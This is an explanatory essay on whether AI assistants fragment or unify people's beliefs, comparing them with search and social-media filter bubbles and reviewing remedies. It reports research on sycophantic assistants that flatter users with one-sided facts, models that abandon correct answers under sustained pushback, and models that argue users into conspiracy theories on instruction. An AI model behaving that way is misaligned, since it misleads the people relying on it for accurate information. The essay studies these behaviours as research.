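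The sycophantic AI also didn't make people more likely to rate themselves as better than average, an effect that Rathje and colleagues had found after a single conversation. The difference could be due to the comparison with a neutral AI, the personal topics or the longer period.

Some effects on people's relationships did persist. At the end of the three weeks, participants with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the AI and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. Participants with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. Both effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic AI would be less satisfied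 about 56% of the time.

These effects could matter for beliefs because other people are one of the main sources of correction. In another of the studies, with 592 participants, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel they had already discussed the matter enough. If the café owner feels that way after asking her assistant about the minimum wage, she may never hear what her waiter thinks. However, participants in the three-week study didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers didn't measure whether those people disagreed with them less.

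The three-week study was also an easier test than Chandra's simulation, where a user returns to the same claim for up to 100 rounds. Participants could choose among 16 topics, so they may not have kept discussing the same belief, and the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant with memory could supply its user with facts on one side of the same political argument for months, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

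## What pulls users toward the same answers

Assistants could also make people's beliefs more alike. If the café owner and her waiter each ask one of a few popular assistants, and those assistants give everyone much the same account of the evidence, the two will hear the same thing however much they disagreed beforehand. There is good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can correct a false belief. But it can also create one, and different models can give the same wrong answer.

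### A few products with similar training

In the newsletter essay *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) makes the case for convergence. OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reports more than a billion monthly users for Gemini. Two people who use the same product may get different answers, but those answers come from the same model.

Different companies' models also have a lot in common. Companies train them on much of the same public text, so they will all assign a high probability to a claim that most reference works repeat. Companies also test their models for factual accuracy, which Kotran argues they must do because their most important customers are lawyers, bankers and other professionals who can't use unreliable answers. Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) summarises a related argument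 from the Financial Times that social networks profit from attention and can blame their users for what appears, while AI companies are responsible for their products' errors.

That incentive is strongest where customers can catch mistakes. A law firm will notice if an assistant invents a court case, but it probably won't cancel its subscription over a bad summary of minimum wage research that the assistant gave to a café owner.

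### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch published an article in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans, to argue that social media is populist and polarising and that AI may be the opposite.

James Rosen-Birch describes Burn-Murdoch's method in a hostile review for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, and gave half of them political beliefs taken from the survey data. The simulated users discussed politics with mainstream chatbots. Burn-Murdoch classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, and concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward experts' views.

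By Rosen-Birch's account, nobody measured whether the simulated users changed their minds. Burn-Murdoch calculated their new positions as a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose the café owner puts the chance of job losses at 70% and her waiter puts it at 30%, a gap of 40 points. If both get an answer of 50% from a chatbot, the formula moves them to 66% and 34%, and the gap shrinks to 32 points. If the chatbot's answers lean toward what each already believes, with 60% for her and 40% for him, the gap still shrinks, to 36 points. Under this rule, two people's estimates move closer together whenever the answers they get differ by less than their own estimates do.

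The simulation shows that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than many Americans' opinions, but not how real users respond to them, because its formula assumes the response. Under this formula, if a chatbot repeats the owner's 70% back to her, she stays at 70%. In Rathje's experiments, people who heard agreement backed by one-sided facts became more extreme. A weighted average can't reproduce that unless the chatbot's position was more extreme than theirs.

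The 20% is also doubtful. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study of AI persuasion published in Science, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that study were told to persuade people, which ordinary assistants aren't. His other objection, that sycophancy rules out convergence, goes too far, because the chatbot in the example above panders and the gap still narrows.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

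Experiments with real people give better evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo the description and rating, and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

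In the first of the two main studies, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group. Of the people who had discussed their theory, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers found no significant return toward the old belief after ten days or after two months. In the second study, belief fell by 12.3 points more than in the control group. Belief also fell among people whose theory concerned fraud in the 2020 election, a subject on which American partisans disagree about the facts.

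A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Later studies found similar effects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), extended it to conspiracy theories about health in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*.

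These results show that people with firm beliefs will respond to evidence from a chatbot, and that the change can last, but not that assistants correct people in ordinary use. The model was instructed to argue, whereas someone using an assistant on their own may ask it to help prove the theory. In Tang's long simulated arguments, several models eventually asserted false claims that they had first corrected.

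### Talking people into them

The same skill works in the other direction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. Nearly all of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

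| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first row, people who began at about 55 points finished nearly 26 points apart, depending only on which side the model took. They also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. On average, the model was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth, though very large changes were more common when it argued against a theory. In that first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, and 7% moved that far toward one.

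When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Companies can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, though the other three current models in the experiment mostly obeyed.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Even in the quarter of those conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. The model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out their context, much as the warm assistant did when it told the café owner only about studies that supported her.

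Two other findings favour convergence on the truth. When a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the last experiment, where people drafted social media posts, arguments against a theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may believe a false claim and still hesitate to pass it on, though these posts were never published.

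People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but political identity didn't predict the size of the change. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. If Republicans see nearly every model as left-leaning, accurate answers will do less to close the gap between the parties than these averages suggest.

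### One statement for a whole group

An assistant that answers one person at a time can please that person by agreeing. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that has to please several people with the same text, and named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with the system involving 5,734 participants.

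Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

The voting rule can select a compromise even when few people rank it first. Suppose a group of five discusses the minimum wage, and the system has drafted a statement for the owners, one for the waiters and a compromise. Two owners rank their own statement first and the compromise second. Two waiters do the same with theirs. The fifth member, a cook, prefers the compromise. Only the cook ranks it first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins under the kind of rule the researchers used. Ordinary training on approval rewards answers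 that the asker likes, so a model trained that way would give each side its own statement.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. A later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), reports that groups were less divided after the process than before. The first statements gave majority and minority views roughly their due weight, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than that.

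People therefore move toward each other when an AI shows them common ground. But they have to join a group first, and the system looks for a statement that members will endorse, whether or not it is true. If all five diners shared a misconception about wages, the winning statement would probably contain it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes criticism from the philosopher Volpe, who doubts that deliberation should aim at consensus at all.

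### Hostility between parties

Chatbots can also change what political opponents think of each other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans. Most of them talked to a chatbot that either played a typical member of the other party or served as a comparison.

People were more willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human opponent. The researchers measured how long people would be willing to think about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation. The average was 9.65 minutes to avoid a human opponent and 5.06 minutes to avoid the chatbot.

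In one experiment, Democrats who had talked to a "Republican" chatbot about the environment rated Republicans at 29.2 on a 100-point warmth scale, compared with 17.0 among Democrats who had discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot. In another experiment, 67% of people who had talked to an opposing chatbot about immigration then chose a real conversation with an opponent over thinking about death, versus 61% of the other participants.

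Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. In the final experiment, the effect was moderate straight after the conversation (0.46 standard deviations) and almost zero a week later (0.05, which could be chance). Pooling two experiments gave a small remaining effect of 0.12.

The chatbots also exaggerated the gap between the parties. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment when shopping, real Democrats averaged 4.15 and real Republicans 3.73, a gap of 0.42. The chatbots' positions were 4.58 and 3.08, a gap of 1.49, about three and a half times as large. Democrats still learned something true, because they had imagined Republicans as even less concerned than the chatbot's position suggested. Someone who already had an accurate picture could have come away with a worse one.

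### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models give much the same answers. The researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and described the answers as falling into two clusters, in which time is either a river or a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this using responses from 15 newer models and those Jiang's team had collected from 43 others. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Models described time as a river in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the older ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics the researchers tried.

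The larger dispute is over how to measure similarity. Both teams used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. Jiang's team treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used answers to unrelated prompts as the comparison. Those typically scored about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt would score higher anyway because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither team collected responses from people, who might also give similar answers.

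These scores are a poor measure of fragmentation. "A higher minimum wage reduces employment" and "a higher minimum wage doesn't reduce employment" would probably score as very similar because they share nearly all their words. Comparing verdicts is more useful. On X, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on only about half of the posts they both rated.

Assistants can also make people's choices more alike. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users had followed. Without information about the user, it favoured popular pages, so its selections were less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. Giving it a profile of the user cut this effect by more than half, but each person's selections covered a narrower range of topics.

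A second study compared the AI's choices of films, books and podcasts with those of 348 people. The version without a profile again chose much more popular items than people did. The personalised version chose less popular items than people did, and again narrowed each person's range. So personalisation can keep people different from one another while giving each of them less variety. This study measured taste, though, and people with similar tastes can still hold different factual beliefs.

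### When everyone gets the same wrong answer

Convergence reduces fragmentation whether or not the common answer is right. In a newspaper column, *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, Mihm (2026) warns that an AI-made consensus could bring a new kind of groupthink.

Shared errors are also harder to catch. Suppose the café owner asks three assistants a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so when they agree, the answer is right about 98% of the time. If the three learned the same mistakes from the same text, they always agree, and the answer is right only 80% of the time. She would see the same agreement in both cases and could easily give it too much weight.

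Her waiter couldn't correct her either, because he would have heard the same thing. When assistants disagree, users at least have a reason to look further.

### Where answers converge and where they diverge

The evidence for convergence comes mostly from questions about well-established facts, on which the same assistant usually gives everyone the same answer. Most of the evidence for divergence comes from political controversies. In Timoneda's tests, for example, GPT-5.5 adapted its answers to users' views on abortion but hardly did so on climate change. Different products also lean differently on such controversies. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini gave arguments from both sides.

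This is the best-supported of the possible dividing lines, but it separates settled from unsettled questions more than facts from values. The effect of a minimum wage on jobs is a factual question, but an assistant can still choose different studies for different people. Grok's softer answers to climate sceptics also show that a company's model can present a settled fact as open. When models agree on the facts, choosing a partisan product makes little difference, as the experiments with left- and right-leaning fact-checkers showed.

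The data only partly support the idea that default settings bring people together and personalisation separates them. Matz's results on tastes fit this idea. The students' chat histories also made answers match their political views more closely when the model could infer their politics. But GPT-5.5's answers on climate change show that a model can know who is asking and still give the same factual answer.

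Long conversations can undo agreement that existed at the start, at least when users never give up. In Tang's simulations, the models gave in more often the longer the user argued, so two users who insisted on opposite answers could begin with the same correction and end with different "facts". The simulations don't show that different models agree at the start, and Grok and Perplexity often disagreed in single replies. Longer conversations also don't always favour the user's view. In Costello's study, believers changed their minds over three rounds because the model kept arguing.

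## Comparison with the filter bubbles of search and social media

Before AI assistants, people worried that search engines and social media would give everyone their own version of the news. Over two decades, researchers mostly found smaller effects than the early warnings had suggested. Whether the same will be true of assistants depends on why those effects were small.

### Two warnings

In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people filter the news for themselves and "wall themselves off from topics and opinions that they would prefer to avoid" (quoted in Iyengar and Hahn, *Red Media, Blue Media*, 2009). He later applied the argument to social networks. *Social Media, Echo Chambers, and Political Polarization* describes the fear that like-minded people would find one another there, hear little that challenged them, and end up in a society too mistrustful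 to compromise.

In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for a narrowing of information that people don't choose. In one of his examples, he asked two friends to search for "BP" during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. One got news and the other got information for investors. Both friends were left-leaning, so the difference probably had little to do with their politics.

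The idea of filter bubbles spread well beyond academia. Barack Obama warned in his farewell address about people retreating into their own bubbles (Bruns, 2019, *It's Not the Technology, Stupid*).

Sunstein was mainly concerned with readers' choices and Pariser with algorithms. The difference affects the remedy, because a more balanced search engine won't help the café owner if she reads only a trade newsletter because she likes it. It also affects what she knows about her own reading, since she knows she subscribed to the newsletter but can't see which articles a search engine ranked too low for her to notice.

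You can't tell from a one-sided reading list whether the reader's choices or a recommendation system produced it. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* that studies have focused on one or the other, so it is unclear how the two interact. With AI assistants, they are hard to separate even in principle. When a café owner mentions to an assistant that she is fairly sure jobs will disappear, she influences the answer without having chosen a slant.

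### What readers choose

In spring 2006, Iyengar and Hahn showed 1,023 registered American voters four headlines on a topic and had them click on the story they wanted to read. For 772 of them, each headline carried a randomly assigned logo from Fox News, CNN, the BBC or the American public radio network NPR. The others saw headlines from the same set of stories without logos. Any consistent difference in choices therefore came from the logos.

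Republicans preferred stories with the Fox logo and had only about a 10% chance of picking a CNN or NPR story. Democrats avoided Fox but had no single favourite. The divide was widest for politics, race relations and the war in Iraq, but the Fox logo also nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose stories about travel and sport.

A name alone can therefore sort an audience, as Grok's may do among Republicans. But participants in the experiment had little information beyond a headline and a logo. The experiment recorded which story they wanted, not what they read in everyday life or came to believe.

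### What people read

Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, examined browsing records from March to May 2013 for 1.2 million Americans who used a Microsoft browser toolbar and had agreed to share their data. The main analysis covers the roughly 50,000 who regularly read news and opinion.

The researchers scored each news outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. Among the 20 most popular outlets, scores ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for the conservative site Newsmax. Each person's score was the typical score of the outlets they read. Segregation was the typical distance between two people picked at random, with scores *a* and *b*:

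segregation = √(average of (*a* − *b*)²)

It was 0.11 overall, the distance between ABC News and Fox News. The table shows how it varied with how people reached an article.

| Route to the article | News reports | Opinion pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the news site | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Social media | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Search and social media were associated with more ideological segregation than direct visits, particularly for opinion pieces, but people also saw more from the other side through them. Both can be true because someone who opens the same moderately liberal newspaper every morning reads nothing from the right, while on social media the same person might read several outlets further to the left and occasionally a conservative one.

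The high figure for search may come from the words users search for rather than from the algorithm. Flaxman and colleagues note that someone who searches for "obamacare" will find different articles from someone who searches for "health care reform". The same problem arises with assistants when some users write "death tax" and others write "estate tax".

People did read narrowly, but largely out of habit. Of these regular readers, 78% got most of their news from a single publication. For those outside the political centre, less than 5% of the partisan articles they read came from the other side. About three quarters of all reading was of ordinary reports that people reached by going straight to a news site. Only 1 in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantive news.

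These records were collected from desktop computers before many people relied on phones for news. Each outlet also gets a single score, so a liberal column on a conservative site counts as conservative.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to run experiments that could show whether a feed changes anyone's mind, which browsing records can't. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

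*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports what American adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. For 20.6% of users, more than three quarters of their content came from like-minded sources. But political content made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

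In an experiment with 23,377 volunteers, the researchers then changed the treatment group's feeds for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what that group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity, hostility toward the other party and belief in false claims.

The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. With an effect of that size, a random person from the more extreme group would be more extreme than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

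The experiment was more a test of reducing like-minded content than of adding opposing content. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and content from the other side increased only modestly. Participants also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

Of two other experiments in the project, one removed reshared posts and the other showed posts in chronological order. Neither changed political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with one of the researchers. But the chronological feed led people to spend much less time on the platforms and see more political and untrustworthy content, according to a summary from George Washington University, IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

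### YouTube's recommendations

Critics have often accused YouTube of leading viewers toward extreme videos. Researchers can test this by creating fake accounts with fixed habits and recording what the site recommends to them. Hartmann and colleagues describe one such study, by Whittaker and colleagues, in which YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme content but Reddit's and Gab's did not.

Fake accounts show what the system offers someone with a given history, but real viewers might have found the same videos without it. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with programs they called counterfactual bots. Each bot replayed a real user's viewing history, then stopped copying the user and followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the users did, and the difference was largest for the users who watched the most partisan content.

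The two findings are compatible. YouTube may recommend extreme videos to people who watch them, and those people may choose even more of them than it recommends.

### Why the reviews disagree

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers on social media published up to the end of 2023. Of these, 76 supported the idea that echo chambers exist, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. By contrast, a literature review for the Royal Society concluded that echo chambers are much less common than people assume and found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis.

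Much of the disagreement about echo chambers comes from what researchers measured. Studies that supported the idea often mapped connections on one platform and found, for example, that people mostly repost others on their own side. Studies of everything people read and watch, including newspapers and television, tended to find little evidence of echo chambers. Someone can repost only Republicans on X and still watch the same evening news as everyone else.

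The count may also be skewed. Hartmann and colleagues warn that journals may prefer positive findings, and most studies covered Twitter or Facebook, where researchers could get data.

*Social Media and Political Polarization* (2020), a brief for the Swedish research institute SNS, reports that most Americans do not have highly partisan news diets. It argues that digital media alone could hardly explain large changes in public attitudes over two decades. The economist who wrote it also helped study newspaper slant and compare Americans' browsing with their offline news habits.

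Little evidence therefore supports the strong claim that algorithms polarise most people by cutting them off from opposing views. But partisans do prefer their own side's sources, and some people see little else.

Research on assistants could repeat the mistake behind the strong claim. Most of the evidence that assistants diverge comes from audits that find one product giving different answers to conservatives and liberals. Like the network studies, which examined one platform, these audits don't show what else those people read.

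### The reply from X

People who still worry about algorithms can point out that participants in the Facebook experiments had already used the site for years. An algorithm may have influenced their opinions and the accounts they followed before the experiments began. Nature Asia notes that earlier studies could not tell whether this had happened.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the possibility on 4,965 active American users of X in 2023. They randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, which switched the algorithm on for some participants and off for others.

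People who switched the algorithm on became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

The researchers think the reason is that the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. Those people kept following the activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds did not return to what they had been.

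This weakens the inference from the Facebook results, because an influence may have had an effect when it began even if removing it changes nothing. But the effects on X were modest, and Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people supported. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that party loyalty may take longer than a few weeks to change.

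X's algorithm also moved opinion in one direction on average, whereas a filter bubble would have pushed conservatives to the right and liberals to the left. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a feed can have its own slant than that it reinforces each user's existing views.

Assistants could have similar lasting effects through the news outlets they recommend. If the café owner subscribes to a newspaper that her assistant suggested, she will keep receiving it after she stops using the assistant.

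### How assistants differ

| | Search and social media | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Users choose sources and friends, and algorithms rank what they offer | Users choose a product and settings, and the model decides what to include |
| What the system does | Ranks material that other people wrote | Writes a new answer for each request |
| Whether others can see it | Feeds are private, but many of the posts in them are public | Most conversations are private |
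| Whether sources stay visible | Usually, beside each headline or post | Sometimes, as links that many users don't open |
| Whether it argues back | Only other users do | It can correct the user or give in |
| How many suppliers there are | A few platforms carry material from many publishers | A few companies' models write most of the answers |
| Whether the source learns from its audience | Ranking adapts quickly, publishers more slowly | The model itself can change with users' ratings |

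The café owner's search results list several articles about minimum wages. Even if the ones she agrees with come first, she can see that others exist. An assistant may summarize the results in two paragraphs and leave out the articles she would dislike, and the text may not show that anything is missing.

Visible sources also help readers discount a slant. The Democrats in Iyengar and Hahn's study could avoid Fox because they saw its logo. If an assistant repeats a claim from Fox without naming the source, Democrats might well accept it. That could spread both true and false claims to people who would otherwise have rejected them.

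Some philosophers would include distrust in the definition of an echo chamber. Hartmann and colleagues cite Nguyen, who argues that members of an echo chamber don't hear from outsiders and have also learned to dismiss them as sources of information. An assistant could teach users this distrust, or reduce it, when they ask whether a source is reliable.

When a false claim spreads on social media, other people can see the post and reply to it. They can't reply to an AI assistant's answer that only the user has read, unless the user shows it to them. Public bots such as Grok on X are an exception because other people can see their answers. Törnberg and colleagues add that assistants could diverge without users, or even the companies that make them, noticing.

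The last row of the table matters most over the long term. If the owner clicks on stories about job losses, a social network may show her more of them without changing the articles themselves, whereas feedback from an assistant's audience can change what the assistant writes. The difference is one of degree, because newspapers also adapt to their readers.

### Whether the reasons for caution still apply

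The earlier fears about filter bubbles went beyond the evidence, partly because people used search and social media mostly for things other than news. So far, people also use assistants mostly for things other than news, but the surveys don't show how many of their other questions concern disputed facts.

People who used search and social media also continued to get news elsewhere. Most assistant users probably still do, and many use more than one assistant. This protection against filter bubbles would weaken if people stopped visiting news sites because an assistant had already answered their questions.

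Search and social media algorithms have often been less partisan than their users, as on YouTube. AI assistants can also be less partisan than their users, as GPT-5.5 was with climate sceptics. Its answers on abortion are less reassuring because they moved toward the user's opinion.

Finally, experiments that altered people's social media feeds hardly changed their attitudes. This is the weakest reason not to worry about assistants, because conversations with them can change beliefs quickly.

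### Whether the null results carry over

Changing people's Facebook feeds for three months had no measurable effect on their attitudes, while talking with GPT-4 Turbo for eight minutes weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. At first glance, written answers seem far more persuasive than ranked posts.

But GPT-4 Turbo was told to argue against one specific belief, while the Facebook experiment changed whom people heard from, mostly about subjects other than politics. Many of the Facebook experiment's outcomes were also broad attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, and a single claim is probably easier to change than an attitude built up over years. The experiment also measured beliefs about false claims. Those beliefs didn't change, but nobody had argued with participants about them.

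When assistants aren't instructed to persuade, the results look more like Facebook's. A neutral chatbot had no measurable effect on people's attitudes in the 2024 comparison with search, and using a sycophantic AI for three weeks did not make people steadily more certain.

The null results are therefore a reason to doubt that assistants will quickly change people's party loyalties or general outlook. They provide much less evidence about whether the café owner will believe a specific claim about wages and jobs after an assistant explains it and answers her objections.

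Direct experiments on assistants would be more informative than either comparison. Eder and colleagues note that research on personalised AI still relies largely on analogies with social media, search and human conversation. A company could copy the design of the X experiment by switching memory on for some people who had never used it and off for some who had. Months later, researchers could ask all of them about the same disputed facts. A study that just switched memory off for experienced users would miss any effect that came only from switching it on.

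## Ways to limit divergence and their costs

Companies can limit divergence by changing whose ratings train a model, how the model responds to a stated opinion, or what users see alongside the answer. Governments can set rules for any of these. Most remedies work on only one part of the process, and some have drawbacks for the people they are meant to help.

### Changing whose feedback counts

One remedy is to mix feedback from different audiences before training, so that assistants don't learn only from their own users. When Törnberg and colleagues replaced half of each partisan audience's feedback with feedback from the general population, the share of questions that their two models answered differently fell by almost half, to 16.9%.

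A company that can't get its rivals' ratings can reweight its own. Suppose two thirds of its raters are Republicans and the rest are Democrats. To make both parties count equally, it would multiply each Republican's rating by 0.75 and each Democrat's by 1.5. But it would have to know or guess its users' politics, which many of them would dislike. Democrats who stay with an assistant used mostly by Republicans may also be unlike other Democrats, and the weighting gives them extra influence.

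Neither method stops an assistant from mirroring its users, because raters on both sides tend to reward agreement. A company can counter this mirroring with training examples in which the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models, which had agreed with users who got sums obviously wrong. After the extra training, the models followed users' opinions less often. The method worked best when the researchers left out claims whose truth the model didn't know, so it may help less on questions like the minimum wage, where the model has no firm answer.

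Companies can also test a model before release by posing as a conservative, a liberal and someone who reveals nothing about themselves, and asking it the same factual questions each time. Anthropic's test of even-handedness, published in November 2025, varies the request instead of the person asking. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican policy and one for an essay defending its Democratic counterpart, and another model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. With a Claude model as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and GPT-5 scored 89%. A model could pass this test and still tell the café owner and her waiter different things about jobs.

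### Turning statements into questions

The simplest way to reduce agreement is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, compared that instruction with a less obvious one. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. A language model then turned each question into ten statements, ranging from a plain claim to "I am convinced that…". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 questions and statements, and two AI judges scored each response for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

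Responses to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while responses to the same claims phrased as statements scored about 3.6 points higher, or 24% of the scale. Responses were more sycophantic the surer the user sounded, and "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The researchers then had a model rewrite the user's statement as a question before answering. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much the odds of a more sycophantic score fell compared with a similar prompt with no remedy.

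| Remedy | Fall in odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Having the model rewrite the statement as a question, then answer | 62% |
| Having one model rewrite the statement and another answer | 81% |

The version with two models probably works best because the second model never receives the user's opinion. If the café owner writes that she is convinced jobs will disappear, and her waiter writes that he is convinced they won't, a good rewriter would send the second model the same question for both. But the rewriter could also discard evidence that should affect the answer, such as the owner's remark that cafés in the next county cut their hours after a similar rise.

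The questions in this study had no agreed answers, so a lower score doesn't mean a more accurate answer. Both judges were among the three models tested. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the experiment used single, artificial messages, so nobody yet knows whether rewriting would help in a long argument, where models give in most.

Some people already try to keep chatbots from just agreeing with them. ChatGPT users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) ask "What am I overlooking?" or phrase their questions so that the model can't tell which answer they hope for. But people who take that trouble already want to hear the other side.

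Making a model resist its users can go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that measures against sycophancy should not stop a model from changing its answer for good reasons. A model that has learned to treat all disagreement as pressure will keep a wrong answer even when the user is right.

Resistance could also drive users away, but the experiments described earlier suggest that this is mainly a risk for assistants that argue against the user, and much less for balanced or neutral ones.

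### What developers let users change

A rule that lets users change an assistant's tone but not its facts is hard to write, because one instruction can change both. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the instructions for a "soft-sycophantic" assistant include avoiding blunt correction, which mostly affects tone, and treating a user's objection as a strong reason to move toward the user's position, which changes the conclusion. A preset called "gentle" could contain either instruction.

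OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that tone and style can adapt to context without the user asking, while truthfulness and objectivity can change only if the user explicitly asks. The February 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists the user's history among the things that can change defaults such as tone and style. So a saved note that the café owner runs a business may make ChatGPT's answer friendlier, but shouldn't change what it tells her about the risk of job losses.

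The assistant's factual stance is therefore not completely fixed, since a user can ask for a different one. OpenAI allows this on the grounds that an explicit request keeps the change visible. This protects the café owner from a slant she never chose, but she can still get one by asking for it.

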